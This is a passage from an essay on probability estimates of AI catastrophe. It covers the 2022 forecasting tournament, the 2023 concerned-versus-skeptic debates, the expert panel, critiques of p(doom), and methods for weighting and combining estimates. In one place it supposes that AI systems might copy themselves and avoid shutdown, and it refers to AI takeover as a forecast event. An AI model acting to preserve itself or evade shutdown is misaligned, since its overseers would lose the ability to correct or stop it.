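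The evidence on decomposition is mixed. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong published experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting a problem into parts and multiplying helped when the answer was a very large number that people knew little about. For other problems, it often made the estimates worse. The experiments concerned quantities, and people who multiply probabilities also risk the multiple-stage fallacy. On this evidence, we can't assume that Carlsmith got closer to the truth by using six premises than he would have by guessing directly.

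### Four months of argument

The largest attempt to apply these methods to human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups and tried to persuade one another. For questions that nobody can score in time, the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, hoping that careful and honest answers would be the easiest to predict.

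The tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 varied widely around the medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

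*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless uses the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophe, while noting that this doesn't make them correct.

#### The first scores

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how the participants did. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

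| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, since one general advance in language models could produce all four. If we multiplied each column as though they were independent, the evidence would favor the experts' picture of AI progress by a factor of about 65. If we instead treat them as a single surprise of average size, the factor is about 2.8. With that factor, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should put about 74% on the experts' picture and 26% on the superforecasters'.

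Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend. Many of the questions favoured these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would also be right about extinction every year until extinction happened. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining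 the forecasts helped even though the discussion had hardly changed them.

The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with beliefs about existential risk. The correlations were close to zero. A strong correlation would have been some evidence about whether the worried or the calm forecasters were right.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their predictions for that year's benchmarks were too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a combined forecast for 2025 that was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Anyone who now adjusts every forecast upward because of the 2022 misses may overcorrect.

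### Eighty hours each

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or a collapse that left the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The institute published the results in March 2024. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

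| Group | Median hours of work | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, and the skeptics' rose by a fifth. Christiano's answers vary more than that from day to day. Some of the movement also had nothing to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

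Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so they had not simply misunderstood each other. They also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100, with the skeptics giving it a 90% chance and the concerned 88%. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The concerned were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

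Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer together. In the report's example of a good question, a person at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of a reassuring result, which would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Any other result would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 25%. One of the best questions participants found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

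This exercise is the most direct evidence on whether care leads to accuracy, and it isn't encouraging. After weeks of work on a precisely defined question, one group finished at 0.12% and the other at 20%. If the right probability is about 1.5%, both were off by a factor of about 13, and if it is anything else, at least one was off by more. We can't tell from the exercise which group was that far off, or whether both were.

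### The expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for one estimate if AI progress by 2030 was slow, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and another if it was rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without either condition for two of the dates.

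| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

If we ignore anything between slow and rapid progress, the figures for 2030 and 2050 both imply about a one-in-four chance of rapid progress. This agreement is a sign that the figures are coherent, which we can rarely check with offhand estimates.

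The panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 is slightly below the 12% that the 2022 tournament's experts gave to an AI catastrophe, even though AI had advanced faster than those experts expected. The two groups contain different people, which could explain the difference.

The institute compared its panel's figures with Amodei's 25%. Like some journalists, it described his estimate as a chance of human extinction, although he hadn't mentioned extinction.

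The same article introduced a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and the open problem is how quickly their performance declines on other kinds. They could make considered estimates much easier to produce. Averaging a thousand of a model's answers to the same question would remove nearly all the random variation, but not a mistake that all the answers share.

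### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Some critics think no amount of work can make these numbers reliable. In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, but they object to governments relying on the forecasts, because governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and that all three fail for AI existential risk.

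One way to work out an estimate is to look at similar past events, called a reference class. This works well for car insurers, because choosing a different set of past accidents may change the estimate by only 20% or so. It is harder for political forecasters, because an event like Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animals and the industrial revolution, but neither is much evidence of whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

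Another way to estimate a probability is to rely on a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which other people could trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections needn't carry over to AI extinction. They also argue that errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. One forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell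 from their Brier scores that the first is better. This is because the 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred, and on those questions it worsens the expected score by less than 0.0001.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because it depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose we ask a forecaster only about events whose true chance is one in a million, and they say 1% each time. If 1% were right, we should expect three such events in 300 independent questions, with only about a 5% chance of seeing none. A few hundred questions could therefore expose someone who exaggerates rare dangers ten-thousandfold. But the objection about carrying over to AI still stands, since those questions would have to be about something else.

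Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it and because a high p(doom) can signal commitment to a community. They set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, such as the pressure to give respectable numbers that Bensinger described, because they think those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. If they had to choose, they would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, based on earlier research. Scores published 14 months later don't support that choice. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and the experts had been less wrong about AI.

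### Replies

A reader of the essay answered that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it.

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. This is a weak reply, because they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They deny that anyone has given the public a reason to believe these particular estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the more practical argument that probabilities let people keep track of who has been right about AI progress,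 and that governments can use them alongside scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects.

Governments also can't avoid judging the probability of catastrophe by refusing to use numbers. Suppose a safety measure would cost 1% as much as the catastrophe and halve its probability. The measure is worth the cost if that probability is above 2%, so a government that rejects it is acting as if the probability is lower. This doesn't make the available figures reliable. The tournament's two medians for extinction, 0.38% and 3%, fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

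Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To judge a policy, a government needs to know what would happen without it. That is simple for asteroids, which nobody causes. But companies try to make their AI controllable regardless of policy, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no obvious baseline in which nobody addresses the danger.

### What careful work can improve

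A considered estimate can be better than an offhand one regardless of which is closer to the truth. It should contain less noise, though the evidence for this comes from geopolitics, and Carlsmith's estimate still varied with his mood after months of work. Researchers could test this for estimates of AI risk without waiting until 2100. They could ask people the same question twice, several weeks apart, with half answering aloud immediately and the other half writing down their reasons first. If care reduces noise, the second group's answers should change less.

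Careful work also gives people a clearer question. In the 2023 debates, the concerned and the skeptics gave estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 that differed more than a hundredfold. But when the organizers asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected it by 2450. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which a single p(doom) from each of them would not have shown. Fixed wording also helps show whether people have changed their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel returned to a question about AI's effect on society that it had first answered in summer 2025.

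Other people can also find mistakes in published work. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* pointed out that one question made respondents choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option to reject all three. Another reader noted that the question asked people to predict the panel's own later judgment, while the report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. The institute then revised its report, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

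Reasoning that survives such checks can still lead to a poor forecast. In August and September 2025, 277 of the panel's experts estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their medians as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low numbers correctly pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many who gave high numbers cited the head of DeepMind, who had said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. The others mostly ignored this remark or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the one DeepMind had been working on. An event with a 10% chance does happen one time in ten, but in this case the people who had trusted the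 remark came closer than those who had started from the historical record.

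## How much weight should each kind get?

After Hubinger's post spread in September 2026, several critics argued that people should stop giving probabilities of AI catastrophe. Most of their objections apply to considered estimates as well as offhand ones.

### Should anyone give a number?

Gold objects that giving a probability implies evidence as well as expertise. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study whole populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology, and he sees nothing comparable for extinction from AI. He accepts that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he objects to announcing them to the public. He asks people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong without giving a figure.

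Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks only the speaker's reputation supports the number, and averaging many experts' numbers just produces another baseless figure. She would rather people looked at harms AI has already caused, such as a scam in which criminals used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

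Shendruk goes too far when she writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. In the first scores from the 2022 tournament, experts did far better than educated members of the public, although none of those questions could test a forecast of extinction. She also gets Hubinger's deadline wrong, giving it as 2030 a few lines after quoting his words "within the next decade".

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that people make predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make a better decision. Even an accurate forecast may not help with the decision. He retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government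 that somehow knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 10% still wouldn't know which safeguards to require.

People who defend the numbers usually reply that the alternative is words, which can hide a disagreement completely. Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds they had in mind, and was jolted to hear that Kent's own were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, a 16-fold difference in odds.

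Larger groups also disagree about what "serious possibility" means. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which analysts most often took it to mean 60% and policy officials 70%. Only about half of each group agreed within ten points. If Hubinger had taken Gold's advice and called extinction a serious possibility, some readers would have understood a much higher number than the one he gave.

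But Kent also thought that analysts should sometimes refuse to give odds. When an event was important and they had no evidence for judging how likely it was, he wanted them to write only that it was "possible", with no adjective. This would prompt readers to plan for the event without suggesting that anyone had worked out the odds. He warned that it would fail if readers had already seen the word too often about things that didn't matter. Almost any powerful invention could end in disaster, so a reader who learns only that an AI catastrophe is possible has no reason to treat AI differently from other powerful inventions.

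Kent proposed five phrases with fixed ranges for events that analysts could judge. The lowest, "almost certainly not", covered roughly 2% to 12%, and only impossibility came below it. This scale suits coups and invasions, but much of the disagreement about AI is over probabilities near the bottom of it. The AI researchers' median of 5% and Hubinger's floor of 10% would both be "almost certainly not", and no phrase would cover the 0.12% that skeptics reached in the 2023 debates.

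The blogger Scott Alexander makes the general case for numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). If a team of experts says that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%. Space agencies might plan differently in the two cases, so the team should say which it means. He denies that people who give a percentage are claiming any special knowledge. A person should give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a coin they suspect is biased in an unknown direction. The number describes how likely the person thinks each outcome is, and listeners can ask how much thought or evidence is behind it.

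The two coins also show why listeners should ask. Suppose the biased coin lands on its favored side 75% of the time, but we don't know which side that is. After one toss comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50% for the fair coin but 62.5% for the biased one. Two people who both say 50% about AI may also differ in how much they should change their estimates after the same news.

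The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a p(doom) describes the speaker's state of mind rather than the world, because no observation could correct it. Both survival and catastrophe are consistent with an estimate of 30%. When a financial strategist told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by mid-century, viewers would naturally have taken this as an estimate of how likely the event was. The essay also accuses people of treating the number as rough shorthand or as a serious input to a calculation, depending on which is more convenient.

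A single outcome can't refute an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. The same is true of a weather forecaster's 30% chance of rain, but people can check thousands of forecasts together. This is less of a problem for a considered estimate whose steps can be checked earlier. Carlsmith's first premise, for example, is about what AI systems people can build, and we may learn whether it is true long before we learn whether a catastrophe happens.

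Harford describes another way to get some feedback. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that uses AI forecasters, covers AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. Its forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

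*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number more modestly, as a quick way into a conversation about reasons. If someone who works at an AI company answers 80%, the author knows to discuss what people in that position should do. If they answer under 1%, the author assumes they probably haven't encountered the arguments. But a low number is poor evidence of ignorance, since the skeptics in the 2023 debates could summarize the other side's arguments well and still gave about 0.1%. The author also concedes that people copy one another's views and mean different things by the term, and doesn't think the term is particularly worth spreading.

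In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky suggests first asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction, instead of a probability. Someone who answers "an international ban on the largest training runs" tells a government more than someone who answers "10%". But the policy alone doesn't show how worried the person is, since one supporter of that ban might put the danger at 5% and another at 95%.

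Some of this dispute arises because people use the same percentage as a report of what someone believes, as evidence about the future or as a reason to act. It is a much better guide to what that person believes than to what will happen.

### What does a quoted number tell you?

An offhand number is informative about the speaker's beliefs if readers can also see the question. Wikipedia lists Jan Leike's estimate as 10–90%, which seems an odd range to volunteer. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the exchange it came from. The interviewer admitted to not having spent much time on a personal p(doom) and guessed that it was more than 10% and less than 90%. Leike replied that this was "probably the range I would give too". Readers of Wikipedia's list can't tell that he was accepting someone else's deliberately vague range.

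A probability estimate adds little evidence about the world beyond the speaker's reasons for it. Alexander compares "Yoshua Bengio's p(doom) is 20%" to "climatologists believe global warming is real". Both are signs that knowledgeable people have arguments worth finding, though neither is itself an argument. The comparison overstates the value of p(doom) as evidence, because climatologists broadly agree and can show their measurements. A listener who defers to Bengio needs a reason not to defer to LeCun, and that reason has to come from their arguments.

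A reader who has only the number can still learn a little from it. Suppose 30% of prominent researchers would give a p(doom) of at least 20% if AI were very dangerous, and 20% would if it weren't. Hearing such a number from one of them chosen at random should multiply the odds that AI is very dangerous by 0.30/0.20, or 1.5. A reader who started at 5% would move to about 7%. But reporters don't choose at random. If a reporter set out to find a worried researcher and would have found one whether or not AI was very dangerous, the quotation shouldn't change the reader's estimate at all.

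A considered estimate deserves more weight mainly because it includes the reasons, which readers can check for themselves.

### When is a rough number enough to act on?

For some decisions, an estimate's order of magnitude is enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. Humanity might still survive such a technology, so someone who puts extinction at 0.1% could easily put its arrival above 1%.

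*If Anyone Builds It* goes much further. It objects to p(doom) but holds that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately. On that view, as in Hinton's bus example, the difference between 10% and 20% hardly matters.

How exact the estimate needs to be depends on how drastic the proposed action is. Suppose, for illustration, that research on controlling AI is worth funding if the risk is above 0.1%, and that halting AI development is worth it only above 10%. People who put the risk at 1% and 5% would agree to fund the research and not to halt development, so they wouldn't need to resolve their disagreement about the number. People at 5% and 20% would have to resolve theirs before they could agree about a halt. The skeptics who finished the 2023 debates at 0.12% were so close to the lower threshold that noise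 in their estimates could change whether they supported the research.

Gowers supports work on AI safety without estimating the probability of catastrophe. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because he gets that number of lives by multiplying a population of a little over eight billion by 0.001. If the risk were 10% and their work removed a thousandth of it, the expected number would be a tenth as large. His calculation doesn't require the total risk, but it does require the amount by which the mathematicians' work would reduce it, which is also unknown.

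The Cosmos Institute warns that if we multiply the probability of extinction by the whole human population, even a minute probability can outweigh every other cause. It points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability. Institutions can fund several approaches at once, start with cheap and reversible measures, and ask for visible progress before spending more. These methods rely less on any one number, but they still require a rough judgment, because an institution that thought the probability was one in a billion wouldn't fund any of the approaches.

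### Combining two estimates

If someone gives an offhand estimate of 50% and a considered estimate of 10% for the same event, the ordinary average of 30% weights the two equally. A better method gives less weight to whichever kind of estimate varies more.

It uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a difference of one percentage point means more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Christiano said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, which are about −0.7, 0 and +0.7 on this scale. The considered estimate of 10% is about −2.2.

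The method also needs the scatter of each kind of estimate, meaning the standard deviation of the answers the person would give on different occasions. Nobody has measured this for p(doom), so the values here are illustrative: 1.0 for the offhand estimate and 0.5 for the considered one. Each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its scatter, which is 1 for the offhand estimate and 4 for the considered one. The combined log-odds are

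(1 × 0 + 4 × (−2.2)) / 5 ≈ −1.76,

which is a probability of about 15%.

The result depends heavily on the scatter we assume.

| Scatter of the offhand 50% | Scatter of the considered 10% | Weights | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1 to 16 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 to 4 | 15% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 to 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 to 1 | 39% |

The last row is plausible because a specialist's answer may vary little when they recall a settled number on a podcast, while Carlsmith's estimate varied widely even after months of work.

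The gap between the two starting numbers, 50% and 10%, is also suspicious. With a scatter of 1.0 and 0.5, noise alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

### What breaks the calculation

Averaging an offhand estimate with a considered one isn't useful if they are about different events. Christiano's spoken "50/50" was for a much wider range of bad futures than AI takeover. In writing, he put that wider range at 46% and takeover at 22%. If we combine the 50/50 with the 22%, using weights of 1 and 4, we get about 28%, which isn't his probability for either event.

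Weighting also can't remove an error that both estimates share. Someone with unusually worried friends might give estimates that are too high in both speech and writing, and someone who wants to sound sensible might give estimates that are too low in both. If both estimates are off by 1 in log-odds in the same direction, so is their combination. Correcting the 15% for such an error would give about 6% if the estimates were too high and 32% if they were too low.

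Shared errors also limit what a large group can add. Suppose half of the variance in people's errors comes from something they all have in common. Averaging 100 people is then only as good as averaging

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

people whose errors are independent. Shendruk is therefore partly right about averages.

Averaging also counts some opinions more than once if people have heard one another's estimates before giving their own. Suppose that Ana, thinking independently, would say 40%, and Ben and Carla would each say 10%. The average of these estimates, taken in log-odds like every average in this example, is about 17%. But Ana announces her number first. Ben averages it with his own and reports about 21%. Carla averages both their reported numbers with her own and also reports about 21%. The average of the three published numbers is 27%.

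Ana's opinion now has two thirds of the weight and Carla's has a ninth. Ben and Carla reasonably allowed for what other people think, but the compiler made a mistake by averaging numbers that already contained averages. Hinton's 10–20% would cause the same problem in a list that also included the colleagues whose views he had allowed for. Considered estimates can cause it too. Carlsmith had already made some allowance for thoughtful people who worry less than he does, so averaging his number with theirs counts their views twice.

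### Using a quoted estimate

Readers, reporters and compilers seldom need a weighted average. They need to know what a number refers to before they repeat it, and five steps will usually tell them:

1. Find the original words in a recording, a transcript or the person's own post.
2. Record the question, the event, the date by which it would happen and any conditions, along with the day the person gave the answer. Where something is missing, write "not stated".
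3. Look for a later written statement by the same person.
4. Use the written statement if it addresses the same event. If it addresses a different one, keep both numbers and label each with its event.
5. Never average numbers that have different definitions, even when they come from one person.

In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

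Alexander gave the two figures in separate posts. Pinker links each figure to its post but presents them as the ends of a single range. A range would suggest that Alexander was unsure where between them the answer lay, whereas two separate figures could mean that he changed his mind, that he was answering different questions or that his estimates are noisy. The two figures are 0.7 apart in log-odds, about the same as the gap between Christiano's 50% and 66%.

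The date needs more care. Pinker says Alexander hasn't given one, but then cites *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, and notes that its authors considered 2027 the most likely year. Since Pinker was writing in November 2026, a hurried reader could conclude that Alexander saw at least a one-in-five chance of extinction within about a year. But in the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and Pinker acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027.

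In his 2024 essay defending probabilities, Alexander put the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%. This estimate is in writing, has a specific event and deadline, and matches the lower of Pinker's two figures. But it isn't fully considered, because he doesn't explain how he reached it. He also gives it in a playful list with two other probabilities, one of which repeats a number from his made-up example about Joe Biden's impeachment, so he may have meant the 20% partly as an illustration.

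A careful reporter could write that in 2024 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20% and did not show how he reached the number. Readers could then compare his estimate with the 2022 tournament's medians for the same event and deadline.
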